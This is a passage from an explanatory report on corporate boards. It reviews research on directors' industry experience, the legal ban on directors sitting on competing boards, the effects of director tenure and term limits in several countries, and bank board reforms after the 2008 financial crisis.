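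The method still showed that experts reduced abnormal accruals and misreporting, but the link between neighbours and experts was weak. Its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 1.84, below the common threshold of a little over 3. The estimated effect on accruals was also about five times as large as in the simpler comparison, which is typical of a weak link. Neighbouring companies may also share auditors and hire each other's accountants, which could affect their accounts whoever sits on the board.

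Masulis and colleagues used a similar count of neighbours in their study of S&P 1500 companies from 2000 to 2008. Companies with a higher share of industry experts tended to have a higher market value relative to book value, fewer corrections to past accounts, and more patents and citations. Independent directors without industry experience had no such link with market value. These findings widen the range of benefits, but the study's correction for companies' choice of directors has much the same weakness.

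*Is Director Industry Experience Valuable?* (von Meyerinck, Oesch and Schmid, 2016) examined how share prices reacted to 688 appointments of outside directors to S&P 500 boards. Prices rose by about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more when the new director had industry experience. They also fell further when a director with industry experience died, which is a useful test because companies do not choose when deaths happen. But von Meyerinck and colleagues could not rule out that the companies with the most to gain from industry experience had chosen directors who had it. Share prices also reflect what investors expect of a director, not what the director has done.

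A change in trade policy provides a cleaner test, though of knowledge about a country rather than an industry. In 2000 the US Congress made normal tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, which encouraged American manufacturers to do business in China. Jun-Koo Kang reports in *Board Structure, Director Expertise, and Advisory Role of Outside Directors* that companies in the most affected industries then added more directors with experience of China. Companies with more of these directors had better share-price reactions to their Chinese investments and better operating performance afterwards, but only if the directors lived in the United States. Directors living abroad missed more board meetings, and companies with more of them restated their accounts more often, which suggests that expertise is of little use for monitoring when directors are absent.

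### Where industry experience helps most

If industry experience makes up for what outsiders cannot see, it should be most valuable at companies that are hard to understand. Wang and colleagues found that the reduction in abnormal accruals was more than two and a half times as large at companies whose share prices moved a lot for company-specific reasons, a common sign that outsiders know little about a company. They got similar results using analysts' disagreement, one of the measures in Duchin and colleagues' index of information cost.

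There are two likely reasons. Managers at such companies probably adjust the accounts more, so there is more for a director to catch. Directors without industry experience are also less likely to catch the adjustments, because they don't know what normal accounts look like. At a company that is easy to understand, analysts and auditors may already have asked the obvious questions.

Masulis and colleagues found the same pattern in market values. Among companies that did research, were followed by few analysts or had analysts who disagreed, those with industry experts on their boards had higher values. There was no significant difference among other companies. Duchin and colleagues had found that outside directors in general did the most harm at companies like those in the first group. Both results could be right, since the expertise Duchin and colleagues controlled for did not include experience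 in the company's own industry. Industry experts may be most valuable at companies that ordinary outside directors know too little about.

Kang, Kim and Lu (2018) found the opposite in *Does Independent Directors' CEO Experience Matter?*. They studied independent directors who had been chief executives in the same industry, and measured growth in value added, roughly what a company earns above the cost of the goods and services it buys in. These directors helped most where outsiders could easily get information about the company. They seemed to help by steering companies towards more valuable research and better innovations. Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren, in *Director skill sets*, cite the same research as finding that industry experience is insignificant in some circumstances.

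The difference may be due to the directors' tasks. An audit committee receives the accounts whether or not the chief executive wants to confide in it, and industry experience helps its members interpret them. Directors advising on research need to know which projects the company has and how they are going, so their industry experience is useful only if somebody tells them. Adams and Ferreira's theory would suggest this, because the chief executive can withhold such information from a board she fears.

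How recently the director worked in the industry also matters. Wang and colleagues found that experts with industry experience from the past ten years were associated with smaller abnormal accruals, while experts with only older experience had no detectable effect. Experience as an executive gave clearer results than experience as an outside director. They suggest that outside directors learn about an industry partly from what managers choose to tell them. But the estimates for executive and outside director experience were close, so the difference could be due to chance.

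### Why competitors cannot share directors

The people with the most current knowledge of an industry often run competing companies, and American law keeps them off the board. The U.S. Code's *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024), which contains Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing companies at once. It applies when each company's capital and retained profits exceed a threshold, which the Code sets at $10 million, subject to adjustment. Someone who sits on both boards might discourage one company from competing hard with the other, and could easily help them collude. Showing that the arrangement did no harm is not a defense.

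The law forbids only simultaneous service, so a company can appoint a competitor's former executive. It can also appoint a current executive from another part of the industry, as the frozen-food company would if it chose a brewer. The former executive's knowledge is going out of date, and the current executive's knowledge only partly applies. Kang and colleagues found that the gains were larger for directors who were still chief executives and whose experience was in more similar industries, so the ban rules out some of the directors who might help most.

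Many companies break the rule against sharing directors with competitors. Lemley and Van Loo (2025), in *Overlapping Directors as a Competition Problem*, found that 8.1% of the companies for which they knew at least five board members shared a director with a direct competitor. The full article, *Anticompetitive Directors*, reports 18.2% for pharmaceuticals and biotechnology. About 65% of the shared directors were leaders of investment funds with stakes in the companies, so they may have been there as much to protect an investment as to lend expertise.

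For decades the authorities rarely enforced the ban, and the usual remedy is just to remove the director, but this has begun to change. According to Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny's Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review*, the Federal Trade Commission in 2023 concluded its first such case in 40 years, and twelve directors resigned in 2022 and 2023 under pressure from the Department of Justice. Gizmodo reported that in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over the AI company OpenAI, the two agencies argued that a director's resignation does not by itself end a claim under the ban.

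Researchers disagree about whether the ban should be looser. Lemley and Van Loo want stronger enforcement overall but would consider allowing some overlap at young companies in markets where experts are scarce and that are not dominated by a few large firms. *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025) describes possible benefits when competitors share directors, such as less duplicated research, but warns against assuming the same of businesses such as grocery shops. Other research links shared directors to higher prices and fewer new products, so some of the value that well-connected directors bring to shareholders may come at customers' expense.

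### Directors from suppliers and customers

Companies can get around the ban by recruiting directors from related industries, meaning people who are executives or directors of companies in the industries that supply them or buy from them. Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014) studied such directors in *Board Expertise*. The frozen-food company, for example, could recruit someone from a refrigeration manufacturer or a supermarket chain.

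Companies with such directors had higher Tobin's Q and return on assets, after corrections for the fact that companies choose their boards. The gains were substantially larger where outsiders had more trouble getting information. Companies with such directors also coped better with shocks to their industry and took less time to turn spending on supplies into cash from customers. Share prices rose when companies announced the appointments.

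Most of these benefits sound more like advice than monitoring. A supermarket executive can tell the frozen-food company that demand for ready meals is falling. He can also warn the board if the chief executive blames a bad year on a fall in demand that other suppliers did not see. Dass and colleagues argue that this knowledge improves monitoring, but higher profits or a higher Tobin's Q could come from either advice or monitoring.

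These directors have their own conflicts of interest. The refrigeration executive might favour replacing equipment that only needs repair, and either director could pass the company's plans to its competitors. A director whose employer does a lot of business with the company also fails the stock exchange's test of independence. Dass and colleagues conclude that companies appoint such directors when the benefits outweigh these risks. That is reasonable for profits, since the company bears both the benefits and the risks, but it is no assurance that the directors will speak up about safety.

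### Friendship with the chief executive

The compromised-monitor hypothesis depends partly on social ties. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, found that 87% of the boards they studied were conventionally independent, but only 62% were also socially independent of the chief executive. Boards that were independent in both senses paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance and were more likely to dismiss them when performance was poor.

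Ties may also bring information. Researchers can estimate how much directors know from their profits on trading the company's shares. Masulis and colleagues cite a study in which independent directors made money on these trades, but significantly less than the company's executives. Sieh and Hong, in *How Social Ties Affect Our Economy*, describe research in which independent directors with social ties to senior executives gained more private information and earned significantly more than those without. These ties were similar to those in Schmidt's study of mergers.

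This is more direct evidence than the Swedish survey provides that friendship helps directors learn about a company. It does not show that they use the knowledge to benefit shareholders, and their trading on it suggests that some use it to benefit themselves. Together with Hwang and Kim's results, it fits the basic trade-off in Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a friendlier board gets more information but intervenes less.

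Industry experience and friendship are different, though they often go together. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that, on average, experts' knowledge outweighs any sympathy they feel for the chief executive, at least in overseeing accounts and pay. But they did not measure whether each expert knew the chief executive, so some directors could be badly compromised despite the average benefit. Chief executives do not seem to find industry experts easy to have on a board, since Masulis and colleagues found fewer of them on the boards of powerful chief executives. The experts also did less to prevent accounting errors where chief executives were well protected from removal.

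### What industry experience cannot supply

A director with industry experience knows how companies in that industry work and how they usually go wrong. Someone who has run cold stores, for example, knows that temperature alarms give false alarms and that tired night shifts switch them off. That director can ask for the alarm's overnight records, instead of asking whether the company has an alarm, and can judge whether the answer is reasonable.

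A director from the same industry still does not know whether this company's night shift is switching off an alarm. He can learn that only from the people on the shift, their manager or perhaps the alarm's records, and he needs someone to pass it on. An expert's questions are harder to evade than a layman's, but a chief executive who does not know about the problem cannot answer them, and one who does know can still choose what information to send him.

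Experience can also make a director overconfident. He may trust the company's alarms because those at his old company were reliable, or rely on knowledge of technology that has changed since he left. This is probably a greater danger when the industry is changing quickly or the company is doing something nobody in the industry has tried.

Other directors have to understand the expert too. Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren studied the reasons American companies gave for nominating directors between 2010 and 2013, and found that boards with a wider range of skills did not have a higher Tobin's Q, and that companies did better when directors' skills had more in common. A lone expert may struggle to persuade colleagues who cannot judge his concerns. Every board in the sample had someone with finance or accounting skills, but only 27.6% had someone whose nomination mentioned risk management.

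When an industry's usual practice is unsafe or harmful, an expert from that industry is likely to accept it. *Industry-Specific CEO Experience on Boards and Environmental Innovation* (Karasamani, Magidou and colleagues, 2025) studied American companies from 2001 to 2021. Companies whose independent directors had been chief executives in the same industry produced fewer green patents, but had better financial performance and higher market values. The effect was stronger in states with weak environmental regulation, where companies had more choice. Karasamani and colleagues think these directors guided their companies well by keeping green innovation in line with industry norms and away from unprofitable projects.

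Shareholders may well agree, but people who live with the pollution might not. The same could happen with the ammonia in the frozen-food company's cold store. A director who has spent thirty years around ammonia will know how to check the valves but may never ask whether the company should be using something safer.

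## Does long service make directors better informed or less independent?

An industry expert who joins a board knows the industry but not the company. Directors can learn about the company by staying on its board, but the longer they stay, the closer they may grow to the managers they monitor. Several countries therefore limit how long a director can serve and still count as independent. Most of the evidence on such limits concerns share value, profits, accounts and pay, and none of it measures safety.

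### How time changes a director

New independent directors often start with little relevant knowledge. In *On Long-Tenured Independent Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017), Harvard Business School professor William George says he had industry-specific knowledge on none of the nine boards where he served as an independent director. Long service lets such directors see how the company handled earlier crises.

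Suppose a director of the frozen-food company is in her twelfth year. She remembers that the company replaced the cold store's alarm eight years ago because it gave too many false alarms, so she thinks to ask whether the new one does the same. But she also approved the replacement and has dined with the chief executive every Christmas since. She is more likely than a newcomer to notice a problem with the alarm, but she may be less likely to press the chief executive about it.

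Here is a made-up example of how the two effects combine. A problem gets attention only if the director both notices it and raises it, so the last column is the product of the other two.

| Years on the board | Chance of noticing a problem | Chance of raising it if noticed | Chance of doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| 5 | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 10 | 65% | 80% | 52% |
| 15 | 72% | 65% | 47% |
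| 20 | 75% | 50% | 38% |

A director learns quickly at first and then more slowly, while her independence declines faster in later years. Her effectiveness therefore rises and then falls, although she never stops learning. The peak would come later at a company that takes longer to understand, and earlier under a chief executive who is good at winning directors over.

### Where the turning point lies

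Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie board*, looked for this pattern in S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2010. Their sample had 2,222 companies and 12,846 yearly observations. They measured board tenure as the average number of years that a company's outside directors had served, which was 8.2 years for the typical board, and estimated an equation of this form:

*Q* = β₁*T* + β₂*T*² + other factors

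Here *Q* is Tobin's Q and *T* is board tenure in the previous year. If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, *Q* rises with tenure up to −β₁/(2β₂) years and falls afterwards. The other factors included permanent differences between companies, so the estimates come from changes within each company over time.

*Q* peaked at an average director tenure of about ten years. Huang and Hilary report that *Q* rises by 0.022 as average tenure goes from five years to seven, and by about half as much as tenure falls from thirteen to eleven. Those changes imply coefficients of about 0.028 on tenure (β₁) and about −0.0014 on tenure squared (β₂), which put the peak at ten years. For a company with $100 million of assets, going from five years to seven adds about $2 million of market value. This is far smaller than Duchin and colleagues' estimates for adding an outside director, and easier to believe.

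Return on assets, acquisition quality and financial reporting quality followed the same curve, and chief executives' pay was best controlled in the middle range.

Huang and Hilary also compared boards whose directors had served eight to eleven years on average with shorter- and longer-serving boards at different kinds of company. Short service was associated with lower company value and profits only where the company was hard to learn about, judged by the same three analyst measures that Duchin and colleagues used. Long service did more damage where the chief executive was powerful, for example as the company's founder or board chair. Both results would be expected if short-serving directors lack knowledge and long-serving ones lack independence.

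A struggling company may fail to attract new directors and keep its old ones too long, which would make long service look harmful. To deal with this problem, Huang and Hilary studied 151 sudden deaths of outside directors. If a board's five outside directors average eight years of service and the one with sixteen years dies, the average drops to six, further from ten. If the five average fourteen years and the one with twenty-six dies, the average drops to eleven, closer to ten.

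*Do Investors Care About Director Tenure* (2017) examines 274 sudden deaths of directors and reports a curved relationship between directors' years of service and how investors value them. Share prices fell by 1.4% on average when a death moved the board's tenure away from ten years and rose by 1% when it moved the board's tenure closer. This is good evidence that investors care about tenure, but it doesn't show what the remaining directors went on to do.

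### Why other studies disagree

Two studies of very long service reached opposite conclusions. *Length of Board Tenure and Outside Director Independence* (Vafeas, 2003) examined directors who had served twenty years or more. Chief executives earned more when such directors sat on the compensation committee, especially if the chief executive was powerful. Vafeas concluded that companies need term limits.

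Dou, Sahgal and Zhang (2015), in *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits*, studied independent directors who had served at least fifteen years and concluded that term limits may be misguided. These directors attended more meetings and sat on more committees. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of holding on to your board members*, an additional long-serving director on the compensation committee was associated with about 3.2% less pay for the chief executive, and one on the audit committee with a roughly 25% lower chance of deliberate misreporting. Their companies were also more likely to replace a chief executive after poor share returns, and made fewer but better acquisitions.

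The results probably differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of directors. Vafeas used data from 1994, before the American reforms, and his long-serving directors were almost twice as likely as others to work in a profession with links to management. Those links could have raised the chief executive's pay regardless of how long the directors had served. Dou and colleagues counted only independent directors, mostly in years when the rules on independence were stricter.

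The studies also measure different things. A board with one director of twenty years' service and four of three years' service has a very long-serving director, but Huang and Hilary would class it as short-serving because its average is 6.4 years. Since the median board in their sample averaged 7.7 years, keeping one more veteran would have moved most boards towards the peak. Dou and colleagues' results therefore do not really contradict Huang and Hilary's.

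Directors who last fifteen years are a selected group, because companies presumably try to drop poor directors before then. A new director kept on for fifteen years regardless of performance might not turn out as well.

Directors' age also complicates the comparison. In *Directors Older and Wiser or Too Old to Govern*, Masulis, Wang and colleagues found that older independent directors attended fewer meetings and were less likely to serve on key committees, whereas Dou and colleagues found that long-serving directors attended more meetings and were more likely to serve on those committees. The two groups overlap only partly, as the correlation between directors' age and tenure was only 45% in Huang and Hilary's data.

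### Formal and actual independence

The New York Stock Exchange's independence tests do not include length of board service, so a director who has worked with the same chief executive for twenty-five years can pass all of them.

Years of service are only a rough guide to independence, because it also matters whether a director joined before or after the chief executive took office. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) found in *Co-opted Boards* that as the share of co-opted directors, those who joined afterward, rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Their pay also rose, without becoming more closely tied to performance.

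Suppose two directors of a frozen-food company have each served ten years. If the chief executive arrived two years ago, they owe her nothing and know the business better than she does. If she has been in charge for fifteen years and helped choose them both, they may be less independent of her. A nine-year limit on directors' service would apply to them equally in both cases.

*Outside Director Tenure Length* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2023) describes research by Bonini and co-authors, who found that long-serving directors added more value when they had been through more changes of chief executive and when the company was complex. Huang and Hilary found that long service did more harm when the chief executive had also been in office for a long time.

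### The rules in 2026

Most countries that set a limit have chosen between six and twelve years:

| Place | Limit | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 9 years | The board may still call the director independent if it explains why |
| France | 12 years | The director no longer counts as independent |
| Singapore | 9 years | The director no longer counts as independent |
| Hong Kong | 9 years, fully in force from 2031 | The director must give up the independent seat, but may return after a break |
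| South Korea | 6 years, or 9 across a business group | Shareholders cannot re-elect the director |
| China | 6 years | The director must give up the independent seat |

Britain's nine-year provision follows the "comply or explain" approach of the Cadbury Report. As Huang and Hilary describe the code, the board must explain why a director who has served longer than that still qualifies as independent, but a director who no longer qualifies can stay on the board. People often describe the provision as a limit on service itself, and Brookings' *The trend towards board term limits is based on faulty logic* says companies must end a director's service or explain.

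Hong Kong used to let shareholders vote to keep an independent director beyond nine years. HKEX's *Exchange Publishes Conclusions on Corporate Governance Code Enhancements* (2024) sets out a hard nine-year cap. It will apply to most of a company's independent directors by its first annual meeting on or after 1 July 2028, and to all of them by its first annual meeting on or after 1 July 2031. Directors can return after a three-year break, according to Howse Williams' *Review of Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rules* (2024).

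Singapore used to let long-serving independent directors stay if they won a special shareholder vote. Its exchange regulator announced a nine-year limit on their tenure in January 2023, according to the OECD (2025).

### What caps did to boards

South Korea provides the best evidence, because its cap on director tenure took effect quickly and companies there must publish how each outside director votes. The government announced the cap in September 2019 and brought it into force in January 2020. Kim and colleagues counted 782 long-serving directors at 629 non-financial companies, about a third of those they examined. About 380 of these directors had left by the end of the March 2020 shareholder meetings, and the rest could finish their terms.

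After the announcement of the tenure cap, shares in companies with long-serving directors did better on average than shares in similar companies without them. Having a long-serving director added an estimated 3.5 percentage points to the share-price reaction at companies with the worst governance rating, but subtracted about 3.7 points at those with the best. Investors seem to have thought that the cap would remove entrenched directors from bad boards and experienced ones from good boards.

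The government announced other governance reforms on the same day, which could have affected badly governed companies most. But prices moved in much the same way in January 2020, when the government published only the final text of the cap.

New directors also dissented more often than the long-serving directors they replaced. The long-serving directors voted against proposals 0.05% of the time in 2018 and 2019, about a third of the rate among other outside directors on the same boards. Their replacements did so about 0.2% of the time in 2020 and 2021. That is a fourfold increase, but the counts are small, at roughly 4 votes out of 7,770 before the cap and 20 out of 10,189 after it. The later votes also took place during the pandemic, when boards may have had more to argue about. A vote against management shows that a director was willing to object, but it doesn't show that she understood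 the proposal.

It is too early to measure any effect of Hong Kong's tenure cap on performance. *不足1%恒生大型股公司董事具AI專長* (李, 2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton that found companies were already renewing their boards faster because of the cap. Fewer than 1% of directors at the large companies it covered had a background in AI or cybersecurity. The vacancies could help fill that gap, but the cap does not require companies to use them that way.

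### What a cap costs when knowledge takes years to build

Huang and Hilary's ten-year peak is for the average tenure of the whole board, so it does not by itself support a nine-year limit on each director. If every director serves to the limit and the company replaces them at regular intervals, average tenure is half the limit, or about four and a half years under a nine-year limit and three under a six-year limit.

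If a board replaces its directors at regular intervals, they would have to serve about twenty years each for their average tenure at any time to be ten. Dou and colleagues, in a view that went beyond their paper, put the best tenure at 21 years, after which the risk of capture by management probably outweighs the benefit of more experience. That would make the average ten and a half years, almost exactly Huang and Hilary's figure.

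A cap on tenure may do little harm at a company that is easy to understand, since Huang and Hilary found no detectable harm from short service at such companies. It should do the most harm where projects last longer than directors do. Tim Boyle, a board adviser interviewed by UNSW BusinessThink, thinks long service matters most in industries such as mining and life insurance, where investments take a long time to pay off, and less in start-ups. If the frozen-food company's new freezing process takes twelve years to develop, no independent director who heard the original promises will still be on the board to compare them with the results.

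New directors have the advantage of not having to defend decisions they didn't make. Old knowledge also loses value where technology changes quickly, as in AI.

Staggering directors' terms limits the loss of knowledge. With five independent directors and a nine-year cap, a company can replace one about every 22 months. When the longest-serving director leaves, the other four will have served roughly seven, five, four and two years, and can pass on some of what they know. If all five had joined when the company listed, they would leave together. Hong Kong's two-step transition should help prevent this, because companies have to replace some directors by 2028 but can keep others until 2031.

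A mix of long-serving and newer directors may be useful in itself. Huang and Hilary found that long average tenure lowered Tobin's Q less on boards whose directors had served for very different lengths of time. The pattern in profits was similar but could be due to chance.

A company can also keep a director after the limit in a different role. Mondo Visione reported that, under the proposal that preceded Singapore's cap, directors who wanted to stay had to become non-independent. The director keeps her seat and her knowledge of the company, but shareholders no longer count her as a check on management. The company then needs enough other independent directors to meet the rules, so its board may have to grow. She may also find it hard to become independent again. Slaughter and May's *Hong Kong Stock Exchange consults on amendments to the Corporate Governance Code* describes an original proposal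 under which time spent on the same company's board in another role did not count towards the break required before a director could be independent again.

Directors may be most useful in their last term before a term limit. Kim and colleagues cite a study of China, where directors dissented more often in their second and final term than in their first. First-term directors want management to support their reappointment, while final-term directors have more to gain from a reputation for diligence, which may win them seats on other boards. In Korea, second-term directors also dissented more often once a limit ruled out a third term. A longer final term would extend the period when directors know the company well and no longer need management's support, which lasts only about three years under the Chinese and Korean limits.

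## Did bank reforms after 2008 put experience ahead of independence?

Many of the banks that failed or needed rescuing in the financial crisis of 2007–2008 had boards that met the independence rules. One was Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 turned the crisis into a worldwide panic. *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025) notes that Lehman's directors had backgrounds in theatre production, broadcasting and acting, among other fields, and that only one had worked in banking. Its audit committee had a financial expert, as the reforms of 2002 intended, but he was in his eighties.

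Britain's official Walker Review concluded in 2009 that banks should put less emphasis on formal independence and more on finding directors who understood banking. Lawmakers and regulators in the European Union and the United States later added knowledge requirements to their rules for banks without loosening the independence rules. In 2020, bank boards still had few outside directors who had ever worked in a bank.

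### Independent boards and crisis losses

Adams (2009), in *Governance and the Financial Crisis*, used data on listed American companies from 1996 to 2007, including 93 banks that held 69% of American commercial banks' assets in 2007. On average, banks had larger and more independent boards than non-financial companies, but their boards were about one percentage point less independent than those of non-financial companies of the same size. Adams concluded that banks were not obviously worse governed than other companies. But banks that received bailout money had more independent boards than banks that did not.

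Receiving bailout money is a poor measure of failure because the American government bought shares in hundreds of banks, some of them in reasonable health. It started with several of the largest, which also tend to have more independent boards.

Share prices better measure what the crisis cost each bank's owners. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with assets of more than $10 billion. The firms' shares lost 29% on average between January 2007 and September 2008. Having ten percentage points more independent directors on the board was associated with a return about four points lower. The study counted every non-executive as independent, so it measured the proportion of outside directors.

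Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, studied 98 of the world's largest deposit-taking banks from July 2007 to December 2008. They scored each board on 25 features that governance advisers consider good for shareholders, such as independence, size and the makeup of committees. Each extra point was associated with a return about five percentage points lower. The worst-performing quarter of banks scored three points higher on average than the best-performing quarter, which would account for about 15 percentage points of the 71-point gap in returns.

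### Why the losses do not show that independence did harm

Both studies measure shareholders' losses. Because shareholders do not bear all of a bank's losses, they can make money when it is reckless and lose money when it is careful.

Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and owes $90 billion to depositors, whom the government insures. Its managers propose an investment that is equally likely to raise the assets to $115 billion or cut them to $80 billion. On average the bank would lose $2.5 billion. But the shareholders' stake, now worth $10 billion, would become worth either $25 billion or nothing, an average of $12.5 billion. The shareholders gain on average because the government would cover the $10 billion shortfall if the investment failed. An independent director who understands the investment perfectly, and cares only about shareholders, would have good reason to approve it.

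Beltratti and Stulz favour an explanation of this general kind, in which boards devoted to shareholders took risks that the market liked at the time but that later turned out badly. The quarter of banks that performed worst in the crisis had gained 33% in 2006, the year before it began, while the quarter that performed best had gained 8%. Their presentation *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, which covers a larger sample of about 165 banks, adds that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were closer to default before the crisis. In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) still leave open the other possibility, that the conventional view of good governance is wrong.

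Erkens and colleagues tested the same explanation and found no support for it in the case of outside directors. Before the crisis, firms with more outside directors were no more likely to default, by a standard estimate, and their share prices were no more volatile. But these firms sold more new shares during the crisis, when share prices were low, to rebuild their capital.

Selling shares at such a time helps lenders at the expense of the existing shareholders. Suppose bad loans have left a bank with assets that could turn out to be worth either $100 billion or $84 billion, with equal chances, and that it has borrowed $90 billion without any government guarantee. If it sells $6 billion of new shares, it can repay its lenders in full either way. New investors will only pay $6 billion for shares worth that much, so the average values change as follows:

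| Value ($ billion) | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| What lenders can expect to get back | 87 | 90 |
| Existing shareholders' shares | 5 | 2 |
| New investors' shares | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 92 | 98 |

The existing shareholders lose $3 billion and the lenders gain it. The actual effects were smaller but in the same direction. In the three days around an announcement, the shares of firms that raised capital fell about 2.3% relative to the world market, and the price of insuring their debts against default also fell.

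Only 57 of the 296 firms sold new shares. When Erkens and colleagues excluded these firms, the link between outside directors and returns was no longer statistically significant. The firms that raised capital were somewhat less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis than similar firms that did not. If outside directors pressed for these sales, they cost shareholders money but made their banks safer, which depositors and taxpayers would want.

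The two studies disagree about the cause. In a test of 41 banks, Beltratti and Stulz found that a higher board score was associated with larger losses on assets but not with raising more capital. Erkens and colleagues probably provide better evidence about outside directors, because their sample is larger and their measure does not combine outside directors with two dozen other board features. Neither study is an experiment. The boards were in place before the crisis, so the losses cannot have shaped them, but complex banks, for example, could have had both more outside directors and heavier losses. Erkens and colleagues got similar results after controlling for board size, which tends to rise with complexity, and for the presence of a risk committee or financial experts.

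### What the Walker Review recommended

In February 2009 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, asked Sir David Walker, a former banker, to review the governance of the country's banks. Walker (2009), in *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, noted that banks with the same regulators and markets had fared very differently, and attributed this to how their boards ran them. He blamed the directors' behaviour much more than the way boards were organized. In a well-run board, the directors challenge management's proposal and reach a decision, which management then carries out, but many boards had skipped the challenge.

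Some directors did not know enough to ask a question about a complicated product. Others may have kept doubts to themselves because colleagues can see a challenge as disloyal, and a board can easily mistake silence for agreement. Walker thought this reluctance was worse on large boards, where a lone critic feels more isolated. The typical listed British bank had 16 directors, compared with an average of 10 at the hundred largest listed companies.

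Walker wanted most of a bank's outside directors to have relevant financial experience. He wrote that such experience, together with independence of mind, would be "much more relevant than a combination of lesser experience and formal independence". The British code made this hard to achieve because it did not count a bank's former employees as independent until five years after they left, and retired bankers were reluctant to join the boards of former competitors. Walker also observed that banks whose former chief executive had become chairman, which the code discouraged, seemed to have done relatively well, though he gave no figures.

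Walker urged banks to use "comply or explain" more freely, for instance by appointing a former executive or keeping a useful director beyond nine years, but he did not insist on changing the code. He asked shareholders to accept a good explanation instead of treating the code as "comply or else". A bank that followed this advice might have fewer formally independent directors than the code recommended, and Walker thought that was better than enlarging an already large board.

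Directors also need more time to gain more knowledge. Outside directors of major British banks typically spent about 25 days a year on the job, and Walker recommended at least 30 to 36 days for several of them and about two-thirds of a working week for the chairman. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's oil fund, objected to a fixed minimum. The Institute of Chartered Secretaries and Administrators warned that companies would be less willing to let their own executives sit on bank boards, which would shrink the supply of people with current experience. Walker kept the figure but applied it only to some directors. He rejected full-time outside directors because he thought they would get in management's way.

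Walker's main structural proposal was a board risk committee, separate from the audit committee, at the largest banks and life insurers. Audit committees had a heavy workload and mostly checked whether management had carried out past decisions. The new committee would consider how much risk the bank should take in future and what new dangers it might face. Walker also wanted every bank to have a chief risk officer who was independent of the business units, could go directly to the committee's chairman, and could be removed only with the board's agreement. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales warned that boards might leave too much discussion of risk to such a committee.

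Walker argued that banks needed more industry experience on their boards than companies in industries such as energy or pharmaceuticals, because a bank's failure hurts society, while failures in those industries mainly hurt shareholders and lenders. But his reasoning applies to any company whose mistakes can do great harm to outsiders, including energy companies. Less than five months after he published his review, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill.

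### What lawmakers and regulators adopted

The Financial Reporting Council's June 2010 revision of the British code called for boards with an "appropriate balance of skills, experience, independence and knowledge of the company". The last of these is close to what economists mean by firm-specific knowledge. The code also asked larger listed companies to put every director up for election each year and bring in an outside evaluator every three years. But it still expected at least half the board at larger companies, excluding the chairman, to be independent, and it kept the nine-year provision.

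The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires every significant bank to have a risk committee of non-executive directors who know enough to understand and monitor the bank's risk strategy. It also limits how many other boards these banks' directors can sit on, to protect their time. The directive does not require the committee's members to be formally independent, but later guidelines from the European Banking Authority call for an independent majority at the most important banks.

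The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to make large banking groups set up risk committees. The Federal Reserve's rule now applies to American bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. An independent director must chair the committee, and only one member needs to have managed risk at a large, complex firm.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had a risk committee when it collapsed in March 2023, but it had lacked a chief risk officer for most of the previous year. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, wrote that the bank's directors had failed to oversee senior managers and hold them accountable. Ferreira and colleagues report that several commentators blamed the directors' lack of banking expertise.

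Recent changes have added duties without trading independence for experience. Under the 2024 British code, boards must state in their annual reports whether their most important internal controls are effective, starting with financial years that begin in 2026. The EU revised its directive in 2024 to tighten checks on directors' suitability and require banks to document each senior manager's responsibilities. It gave member states until January 2026 to bring the changes into national law.

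### What the HBOS inquiries found

HBOS, formed in 2001 by the merger of the Halifax and the Bank of Scotland, nearly collapsed in the autumn of 2008 and survived only through public money and a takeover by Lloyds TSB. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of British MPs and peers, reported on the failure in April 2013 in *An accident waiting to happen*. The report traced most of the losses to ordinary lending, mainly to companies in Britain and to customers in Ireland and Australia. It called the HBOS board a model of "the triumph of process over purpose", though the bank's former chairman had defended the way the board worked.

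In their own report, published in November 2015, the British financial regulators held the board responsible for the failure and concluded that its outside directors did not have enough experience and knowledge of banking. This is the best case for Walker's argument, because an experienced banker should be able to question ordinary lending. A director who had lived through an earlier property crash would probably have asked how much of the lending depended on property prices.

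The commission's work also led to Britain's senior managers regime, which since March 2016 has made named people at each bank answerable to regulators for particular responsibilities. They include the chairman and the outside directors who chair the main committees. This gives the chair of the risk committee a strong personal reason to find out what is going on, whatever their background. The government and regulators began consulting in July 2025 on how to simplify the regime.

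### How much bank boards changed

Ferreira and colleagues collected the career histories of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. They counted an outside director as having banking experience if he or she had been a manager or senior executive at any bank. At the typical bank, 14% of outside directors had such experience. The share rose over the period, but by 2020 it had reached only 17% at American banks and 24% elsewhere. The definition leaves out regulators, auditors and insurance executives, so it probably understates what directors know about finance.

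Independence rose too. In 2006 only Australian and Canadian banks had more independent boards than similar American banks, but by 2019 British and Swiss banks did as well. British boards became more independent in the decade after an official review told banks that experience mattered more than independence.

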